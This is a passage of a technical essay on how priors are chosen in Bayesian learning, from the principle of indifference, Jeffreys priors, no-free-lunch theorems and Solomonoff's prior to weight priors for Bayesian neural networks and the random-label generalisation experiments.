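A rule that turned ignorance into a definite prior would remove the need to base the prior on a population or on personal opinion. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) traces the idea from Bayes and Laplace to John Maynard Keynes, who named it in 1921 and also criticized it.

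The principle needs a list of alternatives, and different lists lead to different priors. For functions on the four inputs a, b, c and d, the obvious list contains the 16 functions. That gives the uniform prior, under which three observed zeros leave the probability of a 0 at d at 1/2. But we could equally list the possible numbers of ones, from none to four, and give each number a probability of 1/5. If functions with the same number of ones share its probability equally, then 0000 has 1/5, while 0001, which is one of four functions with a single one, has 1/20. After three zeros, the probability of a 0 at d is

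(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

Both learners were indifferent, and only one of them can learn from experience.

Indifference makes learning impossible when it applies to the functions themselves. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained in 1950 that this amounts to never letting past experience influence our expectations. Such indifference is also a strong assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gerhard Schurz's observation that someone who adopts the uniform prior over infinite sequences of zeros and ones is certain, before seeing any data, that half the labels will be ones in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

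With continuous quantities there is not even an obvious list. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The puzzle is about functions if we treat the chord as the boundary of a classifier that labels points on one side 0 and points on the other side 1. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when it passes within half a radius of the centre, and the smaller class then covers more than about 20% of the disc. The probability of this depends on how one draws the chord:

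- If one picks the two endpoints uniformly on the circle, it is 1/3, because the second endpoint has to land in the third of the circle opposite the first.
- If one picks the distance from the centre uniformly between zero and the radius, it is 1/2.
- If one picks the midpoint uniformly in the disc, it is 1/4, because a circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the right answer to Bertrand's chord problem is 1/2, because only the method that gives this answer keeps the same distribution of chords when someone moves the circle or changes its size. This is a reasonable argument for straws thrown on the floor from a distance. For a classifier whose two inputs are blood pressure and age, nothing guarantees that symmetry, so assuming it puts information into the prior.

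Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule that gives the same prior whichever parameter we start with. His rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well an observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a noisy label that is 1 with probability θ, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If we switch to the parameter φ = θ², the information becomes I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². Its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor that converts a density over θ into one over φ, so the predictions stay the same. With either parameter, the probability that the next label is 1 is 1/2 before any data and 3/4 after observing a single 1. A prior that is flat in θ gives different predictions from one that is flat in θ².

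This works well for one parameter, but it does not give a usable prior over functions. Suppose that each of n inputs has its own unknown probability θₓ of the label 1. A label observed at one input carries no information about the parameter at another, so the information matrix is diagonal, and Jeffreys' rule (which uses the determinant of the matrix when there are several parameters) gives a product of separate priors:

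q(θ₁, …, θₙ) ∝ Π 1/√(θₓ(1 − θₓ)).

The labels at different inputs are then independent, so the learner can infer nothing about unseen inputs, just as under the uniform prior.

Applying the rule to a network's weights fails in another way. In the tiny network f(x) = w₁w₂x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged, so the two settings fit any data equally well. The same is true around every setting of the weights, so the determinant is zero everywhere and the rule gives no prior. For functions on infinitely many inputs, there is usually no uniform distribution to start from and no determinant to take. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note in passing that uniform distributions over general spaces are ill-defined or don't exist.

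Martin reports that Jeffreys' priors have excellent properties in large samples, but that statisticians still disagree about which default priors are right, if any. He thinks that no probability distribution can describe complete ignorance, and supports this with a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues on "false confidence". The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a posterior with a density. For any probability threshold and any error rate below 100%, there is a false hypothesis whose posterior probability reaches the threshold more often than the error rate.

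To see the theorem in a small case, suppose we measure a quantity θ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, use a flat prior, and consider the hypothesis that θ is more than 0.05 away from 0. The posterior is a Gaussian of variance 1 around the measurement, and it never puts more than about 4% of its probability between −0.05 and 0.05. So if θ is 0, we will be at least 96% sure of a false hypothesis, whatever we measure. θ may rarely be so close to 0, but a defender of the flat prior who says this is making a claim about how often different values occur, which someone completely ignorant of θ can't justify.

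### What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not show

If ignorance cannot supply a prior, perhaps a good learning algorithm can do without one. Wolpert's theorems are the standard argument against that hope. Suppose that there are finitely many inputs and that the labels are 0 and 1. For each input x, draw the probability θₓ of the label 1 independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Draw the training inputs from any distribution, taking fewer examples than there are inputs, and draw their labels using the θₓ. Let R(A, D) be the probability that the classifier which algorithm A produces from the dataset D mislabels a new example whose input is not in D. Then, for every algorithm A,

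E[R(A, D)] = 1/2,

where the average is over both the θₓ and the dataset. The reason is short. At an unseen input, θₓ is independent of everything in D, and its average is 1/2, so any guess is wrong half the time.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who predicts, on three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 ways of predicting from the past. Each way is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories, and never in one history.

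In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert concludes that, loosely speaking, any two algorithms each beat the other on equally many targets. This holds when one counts errors, but not for every measure of loss. If labels are coin flips and the loss is the squared difference between answer and label, then always answering 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25 per label, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) considers cross-validation, which compares several learning methods on held-out data and picks the best. He finds that it has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

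A more general formula makes the role of the prior explicit. With sums in place of integrals, the version that Wolpert gives in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) is

P(c | D) = Σ P(h | D) Pr(f | D) M(f, h), over all pairs of functions f and h.

Here c is a level of error on unseen inputs, P(h | D) is the probability that the algorithm guesses h given the dataset D, and Pr(f | D), the world's posterior, is the probability that the target is f given D. M depends only on the dataset, the measure of loss and c. How well a learner does depends on how well its guesses match the world's posterior. Wolpert stresses that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving such results and that the theorems give no reason to adopt it. Observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not justify an algorithm either, since for every non-uniform distribution that favours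 it there are others that count against it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept Wolpert's mathematics but reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equally good or equally unjustified. The algorithms come out equal because Wolpert averages over a distribution under which nothing can be learned, and he gives no good reason for choosing it. His second argument averages over all priors instead of all functions, but averaging all priors with equal weight gives the uniform prior again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that critics concede too much when they try to prove that the real distribution is more favorable to learning. Wolpert's framework requires some distribution over learning situations, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this assumption needs to be justified first.

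They show that the theorem leaves a guarantee for cross-validation intact. Suppose m methods train on the first half of n examples and the second half is used to choose among them. On average over datasets, the chosen classifier's error exceeds that of the best by at most √(log m / n), whatever process generates the labels. With 1,000 methods and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.026. Anti-cross-validation chooses a classifier within the same margin of the worst. Under Wolpert's distribution, both procedures have an error of 1/2 on unseen inputs, which is practically the same as their error on all inputs when there are far more possible inputs than examples. So the best of the 1,000 classifiers must have an average error of at least about 0.474, and the worst at most about 0.526. The two procedures tie because all the candidates perform close to chance. If one of them is right 90% of the time,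 cross-validation will find something almost as good, and anti-cross-validation will not.

A weaker claim still holds without a uniform distribution. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so every such algorithm has a bias. But Bayes' rule takes a prior as well as data, so it has no bias of its own, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that one should judge it relative to the prior it is given.

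Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument also bears directly on Pr(f). They borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption about the world, but it does not follow that all such inferences need the same one. Similarly, every Bayesian learner needs a prior, but it does not follow that they are all trying to approximate the same distribution. The clinic needs assumptions about moles and cameras, and a spam filter needs quite different ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that these local assumptions still need justification, because they rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. But justifying them is more manageable, since one can investigate moles and cameras.

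### A universal preference for simplicity

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to build a single prior for every problem out of computer programs. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and write its programs in bits in such a way that no program is the beginning of another. For functions that are finite lists of labels, the prior is

q_U(f) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that make U print f and stop,

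where |p| is the length of p in bits. This is the probability of producing f by tossing a fair coin for each bit of the program. Solomonoff's own version deals with sequences that have no fixed end, and adds up the programs whose output begins with the data. Since some programs never stop, the probabilities sum to less than 1, and one rescales them to make predictions. The largest term comes from the shortest program for f, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity K_U(f). Each extra bit in the shortest program halves that term.

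The uniform prior is almost the opposite of indifferent, because it gives very little probability to functions with any pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) shows that at most 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have complexity n − k or less. With two labels and a thousand inputs, fewer than one function in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than its list of labels. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn when the data are simple. Wolpert replies to earlier work of this kind that it just assumes a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorems. The two positions are compatible. Whether the problems people care about are simple is an empirical question about a population of tasks, and it can't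 be settled from the formula for q_U.

The formula also depends on the computer. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every f,

K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c.

The constant c is the length in bits of a program that makes U imitate V, so q_U(f) is at least 2^(−c) times q_V(f). Because c does not grow with the complexity of the function, the difference between two computers matters little with enough data. But c can be large compared with a small dataset. If the imitation program is only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the theorem allows the two priors to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

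It is easy to change which outputs a universal computer makes most probable. Suppose that U gives the 16 functions on four inputs the same relative probabilities as the second learner, so that after three zeros it predicts a 0 at d with probability 7/8. Another computer, V, prints 0001 and stops if its program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, V runs the rest of it on U. V can do everything U can with one extra bit of program, so it is just as universal. But half of all coin-toss programs begin with 0 and so print 0001 on V, which lowers the probability of a 0 at d after three zeros from 7/8 to at most 7/36, or about 19%.

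The same trick works with any function. With a thousand inputs, we could build in a function that agrees with the target on the first hundred and gives the wrong label on all the others. After a hundred correct labels, the learner would give this function a probability of more than 1/2, and so would predict the wrong label for the next input. The next label would rule out the function, but only after the learner had made the mistake. Nobody would choose such a computer, because the built-in function looks unnatural to us, but that is itself a judgement about which functions are likely. Anyone who prefers a "natural" programming language relies on a similar judgement.

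Nobody can compute the prior either, even for a fixed computer. One can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to the total for f each time a program p prints f and stops. The total rises towards q_U(f), but one never knows how close it is, since there is no general method for deciding whether a running program will ever stop.

A cleverer definition would not remove this obstacle. In a footnote, Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prediction method, one can construct a sequence by working out which label the method predicts at each step and writing down the other. The method is wrong every time, yet the sequence is computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. A prior that does well on every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable, and any prior that runs on a real machine is a substitute for it.

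### Which readings fit the 2020 premise

Gelada and Buckman need a Pr(f) that is real, so that a working prior can be wrong about it, and unknown, so that practitioners have to use a chosen prior instead. A frequency among tasks has both properties once the population of tasks is specified. Physical chance would too, if anyone could explain what the chance of a learning problem is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention two assumptions from Giraud-Carrier and Provost that help describe this position. The weak assumption is that the process that presents us with learning problems follows some non-uniform distribution. The strong assumption is that we know this distribution, explicitly or implicitly, to a useful approximation. Gelada and Buckman accept that a real distribution exists but deny that anyone knows it.

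The other readings do not give Gelada and Buckman what they need, which is a prior that exists but is unknown. A subjectivist's prior is an opinion, which its owner should know better than anyone, although many practitioners have never formed the opinion that their prior expresses. Where a rule of ignorance applies, anyone can calculate the prior it gives. Solomonoff's prior is out of reach because logic rules out computing it, and there is one for each computer. It would be the true prior in Gelada and Buckman's sense only if the world's tasks were generated by running random programs on one of those computers.

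So the premise holds for Pr(f | C), where the population C is stated, but not for "the real-world distribution of functions that solve classification tasks". Nobody can say much about all classification tasks at once, but a clinic that specifies skin photographs as its population can collect other tasks of that kind, learn something about their distribution, and check whether its working prior gives them reasonable probabilities.

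## How a prior over functions is chosen for a neural network

Before the clinic can check its working prior against other skin tasks, it has to know which functions that prior makes likely. With a Gaussian process, the kernel shows this fairly directly. With a neural network, the practitioner specifies a distribution over the weights without writing down q(f). The weight prior and the architecture together determine q(f), where the architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them.

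### From random weights to a random function

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units plus another bias:

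f(x) = c + v₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The most common weight prior is a standard Gaussian on each of these seven numbers. Suppose one draw gives w₁ = 1.2, b₁ = −0.6, v₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.8, b₂ = −0.8, v₂ = −1.5 and c = 0.3. The first unit is active only for x above 0.5, and the second only for x below −1. The function rises with slope 1.2 up to x = −1, stays flat at 0.3 until x = 0.5, and then rises with slope 0.6. Each draw gives a bent line like this one, and the induced prior is the distribution of these lines.

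Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, write this as an integral over the weights. For any set B of functions,

q(B) = ∫ 1[f_w ∈ B] p(w) dw,

where f_w is the function that the network computes with weights w, and the bracket is 1 if that function belongs to B and 0 otherwise. The prior probability of B is thus the total probability of all the weight settings that produce a function in B. A learner who wanted Pr(f) now has q(f) in its place, and nothing in the procedure required anyone to look at a single function.

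### Vague about weights, definite about functions

*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, a review by Fortuin (2021), reports that practitioners commonly fall back on a standard Gaussian prior over the weights because formal rules for expressing ignorance are often intractable for neural networks. Fortuin argues that this prior is "not uninformative at all". For a network with a million weights, it puts nearly all its probability on weight vectors with a length between 997 and 1,003. It practically rules out vectors half or twice as long, although nobody has a reason to exclude them.

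The prior over functions becomes even more informative when the weights combine. Take the two-weight line f(x) = w₁w₂x again, with a standard Gaussian on each weight. The slope lies within 0.1 of zero with probability about 22%, compared with 8% if it were a single Gaussian weight. It lies beyond 3 in either direction with probability about 2%, compared with 0.3%. The induced prior therefore gives more probability to both nearly flat and very steep lines, which is not apparent from the weight prior. Fortuin reports a related effect in deep ReLU networks, where the values inside the network become more heavy-tailed with each layer.

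Widening the Gaussians still leaves a prior that favors some functions over others. If each weight has a standard deviation of 10, the slopes become 100 times larger, but their distribution keeps the same shape.

### How the scale grows from layer to layer

In a wider network, each unit adds up many terms, so the width affects the size of the output. Let v be the variance of the values that enter the units of one layer. These values are distributed symmetrically around zero, so a ReLU keeps half of their squares on average, and the mean square of what leaves a unit is v/2. A unit in the next layer receives its bias plus a weighted sum over H such units. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance s², and the bias has variance σ_b², the cross terms average to zero and

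next variance = σ_b² + H · s² · v/2.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that practitioners commonly set the prior variance of every weight and bias to 1, whatever the size of the network. With 50 units per layer, a layer with variance v then gives the next layer a variance of 1 + 25v. If every input is zero, the first layer receives only its biases, and the variances in a network with four hidden layers are 1, 26, 651 and 16,276. The output has a variance of 406,901, or a standard deviation of about 640, in line with the order of 1,000 that Foong and colleagues give for a network of this size. People usually rescale their data so that the targets have a standard deviation of only about 1.

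Such a scale does harm mainly where the data don't fix the answer. In the earlier example with three noiseless readings of a signal, multiplying the kernel by 406,901 leaves the predicted mean at time 2 unchanged, because the factor cancels in kᵀK⁻¹y, but raises the standard deviation of the prediction from about 0.55 to about 350. In classification, the output often serves as the log-odds of a label. Although this prior was meant to be vague, fewer than one draw in a hundred from it would then give the label a probability between 1% and 99% at the origin.

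The remedy is to divide the variance of each weight by the number of units feeding into the next one, so that s² = σ_w²/H. The width then drops out of the rule:

next variance = σ_b² + σ_w² · v/2.

With σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, the variances are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in the hidden layers and 1.94 at the output, where the standard deviation is therefore 1.4. This choice rests on the belief that the function's values should be about as large as the targets, which a person can hold without any opinion about individual weights.

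Foong and colleagues use the scaled prior in their experiments. They concede that an unreasonable prior combined with poor approximate inference might still give useful uncertainty estimates, but say those estimates would have little to do with the exact Bayesian prediction.

### Infinitely wide networks

The scaling also makes it possible to say exactly which prior a very wide network has. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that, with one hidden layer and variances scaled in this way, the induced prior approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, and each contribution shrinks as their number increases. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, as a Gaussian process requires. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

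k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x′ + b)],

where φ is the activation function and the average is over the weights and bias of one hidden unit.

For deeper networks, the same formula applies layer by layer, with each layer's kernel supplying the covariances for the next. Setting x′ = x and using ReLUs gives the variance rule above. Hron and colleagues list extensions of Neal's result to convolutional, residual and attention layers. Neal's result depends on the weights having finite variance. Fortuin notes that weight priors with infinite variance lead instead to α-stable processes.

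The architecture and the variances together determine this kernel. Take wide ReLU networks without biases, with σ_w² = 2 so that the variance stays the same in every layer. Let x and x′ be two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other. Each hidden layer changes a correlation ρ = cos θ into

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two, 0.60 with three and 0.68 with four. If someone observes without noise that f(x′) = 1, the prediction at x is 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.68 with four. A practitioner who adds three layers to make the network more flexible also more than doubles, perhaps unknowingly, how strongly it generalises between these two inputs.

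In the same networks, multiplying an input by 100 multiplies the output by exactly 100. A learner who has observed f(x) is then certain of f(100x), however far 100x is from the data. *The Ridgelet Prior* (Matsubara, Oates and Briol, 2021) makes the more general criticism that the covariance between a network's outputs at two inputs need not fade as the inputs move apart, although it should if uncertainty is to grow away from the data.

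Depth affects which functions a network's prior favours. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew random functions from networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and smooth activations. The deeper networks produced functions close to horizontal lines. The researchers also drew weights for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Each draw put nearly all the images into one class, although the average over 200 draws was fairly even across the ten classes. Their networks already divide by the square root of the layer's input size, so correct scaling does not prevent these near-constant functions. The second learner in the four-input example suspected that the function was constant, and this prior expresses a much stronger form of that suspicion. A learner who used it and saw one image labelled 3 would expect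 nearly all the others to be 3s.

Hron and colleagues proved that if the induced prior approaches a Gaussian process, the exact posterior over functions also approaches that process's posterior, provided that the likelihood is bounded and continuous, depends on the weights only through the outputs, and stays the same as the network grows. They checked this on a small dataset by directly implementing the picture of learning that Rasmussen and Williams suggest. For each of four widths, they drew two million random settings of the weights in a network with three hidden layers, and kept each one with a probability proportional to its likelihood. This left between 3,187 and 8,596 settings per width. At the largest width, 1,000 units, the predictions from the remaining settings were indistinguishable from those of the Gaussian process.

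The same paper shows that, in the limit, the posterior over the weights is the same as their prior, except for the output bias. The posterior over functions still changes with the data, because tiny shifts in very many weights add up. The paper warns that we can infer little from this result about the weights of any finite network.

### Fitting the weight prior to a chosen process

So far the practitioner has chosen the weights' distribution and accepted the functions that came with it. Tran and colleagues reverse the order. They choose a Gaussian process whose draws look reasonable and adjust the weight prior until the network's random functions resemble those draws:

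1. Pick a set of inputs, usually some from the training data and some at random. The method does not use the labels.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process, and from the network under its current weight prior, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values in one collection to turn it into the other.
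4. Change the parameters of the weight prior to reduce the distance, and repeat.

At a single input, the distance between two zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations of 640 and 1 is about 510, so the method would quickly correct a default whose scale is badly wrong. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence does not work well here because, as Fortuin explains, a Gaussian process and a finite network give probability to different sets of functions, which makes the true divergence infinite or undefined.

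In the simplest version, the fitted prior is still an independent Gaussian for each weight and bias, with one variance for the weights of each layer and one for its biases. A second version also draws these variances at random. A third uses a flexible transformation of a Gaussian. It matched the target closely in a one-dimensional example, but Tran and colleagues used it only for small networks because it has so many parameters.

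The main justification given for the method is its performance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, fitting the prior raised the accuracy of a 20-layer residual network from 85.3% to 86.9% for the simplest prior, and from 87.3% to 88.2% for the version with random variances. Much of the improvement over the default therefore came from letting the variances vary, before any Gaussian process was involved.

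### The ridgelet prior

Matsubara and colleagues calculate the weight prior from the target process directly, without any fitting. They use the ridgelet transform, a tool from the 1990s for writing a function as an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. For each possible hidden unit, with input weights w and bias b, the transform gives the output weight that the unit needs:

R[f](w, b) = ∫ ψ(w·x + b) f(x) dx,

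where ψ is a function matched to the network's activation function. Adding up all the units with these output weights gives back f.

The construction first replaces the infinite collection of hidden units with N units whose input weights and biases are random. It then replaces the integral over x with a sum over a grid of D points, so that each output weight becomes a weighted sum of the values of f on the grid. Finally, it takes f to be a draw from the target Gaussian process. The values of f on the grid are then jointly Gaussian with some covariance matrix K, so the output weights are jointly Gaussian with covariance ΨKΨᵀ, where Ψ is the matrix of coefficients in the weighted sums. The output weights therefore depend on one another and on the weights of the layer below, which they do not under the usual prior.

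Matsubara and colleagues prove a bound on the error for finite networks, which Neal's limit doesn't provide. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/√N and another as D^(−1/d), where N is the number of hidden units, D the number of grid points and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the second term takes about a thousand times as many grid points. Even with one input, the network needed about 3,000 hidden units before its draws looked almost the same as those of the target. The computation needed to evaluate the prior density grows with the cube of the number of hidden units.

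The case for the ridgelet prior is strongest when something is already known about the function. One experiment used 43 months of carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii to predict the concentration up to 23 months ahead. Before seeing these data, one can believe that the level rises steadily and follows a yearly cycle, and both beliefs are easy to express in the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process. A network with 500 hidden units and the ridgelet prior gave predictions closer to those of this process than a network with independent Gaussian weights did. The paper presents its experiments as a proof of concept.

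### Priors from Mercer kernels

Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, want a cheaper way to the same goal. By Mercer's theorem, one can break a suitable kernel down into basic shapes, its eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each with an eigenvalue λₙ that gives the variance of that shape under the Gaussian process. The Mercer prior gives a setting w of the weights the density

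p(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σ cₙ² / λₙ),

where cₙ is the amount of φₙ in the function that the network computes. Shapes that are rare under the process therefore cost more. If one shape has eigenvalue 1 and another 0.01, a function made of one unit of the first has a log density of −0.5, while one unit of the second gives −50.

To draw weights from this density, the authors repeatedly move the weights a little towards higher density and add random noise. The direction of each move needs only a rough, unbiased estimate, so they can use a few random terms and points in place of the full sums and integrals. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. As evidence that the draws resemble the target, they compare networks with Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and find signs that the networks converge to it as their width grows.

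However, the formula gives a density at each weight setting, which does not by itself give the probability of a function. For the two-weight line f(x) = w₁w₂x, the density is exp(−½Cw₁²w₂²) for some constant C. This stays high wherever w₁w₂ is close to zero, even if one weight is very large, and its integral over all weights is infinite. The formula alone therefore does not define a probability distribution for this network, and defining one would require bounding the weights or adding a second prior.

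### What copying a Gaussian process gives up

If a network imitates a Gaussian process perfectly, it's unclear why anyone should use the network. Fortuin recounts that the physicist David MacKay asked of the infinite-width limit whether researchers had "thrown the baby out with the bath water". A finite network can do feature learning, which means adapting its hidden units to the task. For example, the units may come to detect edges or fur, so that two photographs count as similar because of what they show. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't do this, because the kernel determines which inputs are similar before the data arrive.

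In a finite network, one can compute a kernel by averaging, over the hidden units, the product of each unit's values at two inputs. This average depends on the random weights, so the data can make some kernels more probable than others. If the likelihood stays fixed as the width grows, the law of large numbers fixes the average and the data no longer affect it. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) shows that the data can still affect the kernel in the limit if the likelihood becomes stronger as the network becomes wider, which is equivalent to keeping the noise constant and multiplying the targets by the square root of the width. The network then has to produce values that are very improbable under its prior, and the posterior concentrates on the least improbable combination of function and kernel that produces them. Unless all the training targets are zero, this kernel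 differs from the one fixed in advance. The result is consistent with Hron and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a likelihood that does not change with the width.

The objection is strongest against the ridgelet and Mercer priors, whose stated aim is to reproduce a given process. Alberts and Bilionis answer that Gaussian processes require too much computation on large datasets, while networks do not. That is a good reason to use a network as a substitute for the process, but anyone who does so gives up the hope that the network might do better than the process. The networks of Tran and colleagues lose less of this possible advantage, because a convolutional network with a few adjustable variances per layer probably can't copy a smooth process on pixels very closely, and it keeps its convolutions whatever the variances are. Its good results on photographs are therefore weak evidence that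 the target process was a good prior for them.

### Reasons given for a prior

Choosing a target process makes the decision visible, but somebody still has to make it. For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues gave the process a typical length scale of about 512, which sets how far apart two photographs must be, pixel by pixel, before their labels become nearly unrelated. It is hard to imagine anyone holding a belief about that distance. Tran and colleagues admit that their use of Gaussian processes is "essentially heuristic" and that no theory shows such priors to be better than others. They point to the success of Gaussian processes elsewhere and to how easily people can interpret them. By contrast, a scientist could defend the yearly cycle of carbon dioxide before seeing the measurements.

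Most practitioners do neither. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that people often skip the choice of prior "out of convenience". The standard prior is still an independent Gaussian over the weights, now typically scaled by width. People use it because it is simple, easy to sample from and supposedly uninformative. Wilson and others also defend it by arguing that the assumptions should be built into the architecture and that the weight prior can stay simple.

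Arnstad and colleagues propose a replacement that is defined on the weights and doesn't imitate any Gaussian process. The weights leading into a hidden unit share a total variance, which is divided among them by a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution that generates random proportions adding up to 1. With four incoming weights and a total of 1, an even division gives each a variance of 0.25. The prior can instead favour divisions such as 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, under which the unit depends almost entirely on one input. The totals are also random, so that the prior strongly shrinks the weights of most units but lets a few units have large weights.

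This prior expresses a belief that most connections don't matter, without specifying which ones do. The evidence for it is mainly experimental. Networks with this prior predicted about as well as the alternatives while using far fewer effective parameters, and they held up under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the inputs designed to cause errors. The advantages were clearest on fairly small datasets with correlated inputs.

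## Whether ordinary network priors favour functions that generalise

Gelada and Buckman's case against Bayesian neural networks depends on their speculation that the usual Gaussian weight priors are generalisation-agnostic, meaning that they don't favour functions that generalise well over functions that generalise badly. Experiments in which networks learned meaningless labels led them to suspect this.

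### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues reported these experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of each CIFAR-10 photograph, with probability p, by one of the ten classes chosen at random. When p = 1, the labels carry no information about the images. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, with the same training settings as for the true labels. As p approached 1, the error on test images approached 90%, the same as random guessing.

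They also switched three standard safeguards against overfitting on and off, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. One was weight decay, which penalises squared weights and has the same effect as a Gaussian weight prior when a network is trained to find the single most probable weights. Networks trained on true labels still did well on test images with all three safeguards off, and most networks still fitted random labels very closely with one or more on. A Gaussian prior on the weights therefore seemed to have little effect on whether a network learned a good function or a bad one.

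But fitting random labels is a poor test of whether networks favour functions that generalise, because no function that fits random labels will generalise. True labels give a fair test, since both functions that generalise and functions that don't can fit them. A learner that favoured none of the functions that fit the training set would get about 10% of the test images right. The networks did far better, so either their prior or their training method favours functions that generalise. To find out which, one has to look at the prior without the training.

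### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov use Wilson's distinction between a prior's support and its inductive biases. They apply it to datasets instead of functions, so the marginal likelihood measures both. The probabilities of all possible labellings of the same images sum to 1, so a prior that favours some labellings must give others less probability. A straight line with random slope and intercept has narrow support because it cannot represent a quadratic. A huge fully connected network has wide support but may spread its probability too evenly to be useful for images. Wilson and Izmailov think that a convolutional network also has wide support, but puts much more of its probability than the fully connected network does on the kinds of labellings that image tasks produce.

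They first show that a prior can fit random labels and still strongly favour some functions over others. They used a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, which is clearly not an agnostic prior. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.4% on the test images. With true labels, it reached 72.8% and 54.3%. (Training accuracy is oddly lower with true labels, presumably because some setting differed between the two runs.) A prior can therefore fit pure noise and still learn from real labels, so Zhang and colleagues' result is not evidence that a prior is agnostic.

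A further test compares marginal likelihoods. By the rules of probability, the marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, each made from the data before it:

q(D) = q(y₁ | x₁) · q(y₂ | x₂, first pair) · … · q(yₘ | xₘ, first m − 1 pairs).

With two classes, a strictly agnostic prior makes every factor of q(D) equal to 1/2, so q(D) is 2⁻ᵐ for every labelling and corrupting the labels does not change it. Wilson and Izmailov estimated q(D) for a Gaussian process on two classes of CIFAR-10 and for a 20-layer Bayesian residual network on CIFAR-10. Both estimates fell steadily as they corrupted a larger share of the labels.

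If the estimates are right, neither prior is strictly agnostic. The estimate for the network is less reliable because it uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one setting of the weights and ignores the other regions that fit the data. A falling marginal likelihood also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The average of q(D) over all labellings is 2⁻ᵐ, but most labellings can have probabilities far below that average, and the true one might merely be less improbable than the rest.

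Wilson and Izmailov also examined the prior itself by drawing random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and recording one of its outputs for images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. Across draws, the outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than the outputs for images of two different digits. This held for weights with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 1, although the correlations weakened slightly as the standard deviation increased. A Bayesian learner uses such correlations to generalise, as in the four-input example.

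Two images of a 7 also share many pixels, so a crude comparison of pixels would probably find some of the same pattern. But a result from Zhang and colleagues, which Wilson and Izmailov cite, suggests that the architecture of an untrained network makes images of the same class easier to group than their pixels alone do. A simple Gaussian kernel on the pixels of CIFAR-10 gives a test accuracy of 54%. The same kernel reaches 71% if the images first pass through an untrained convolutional network with random weights.

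### Counting the functions that random weights produce

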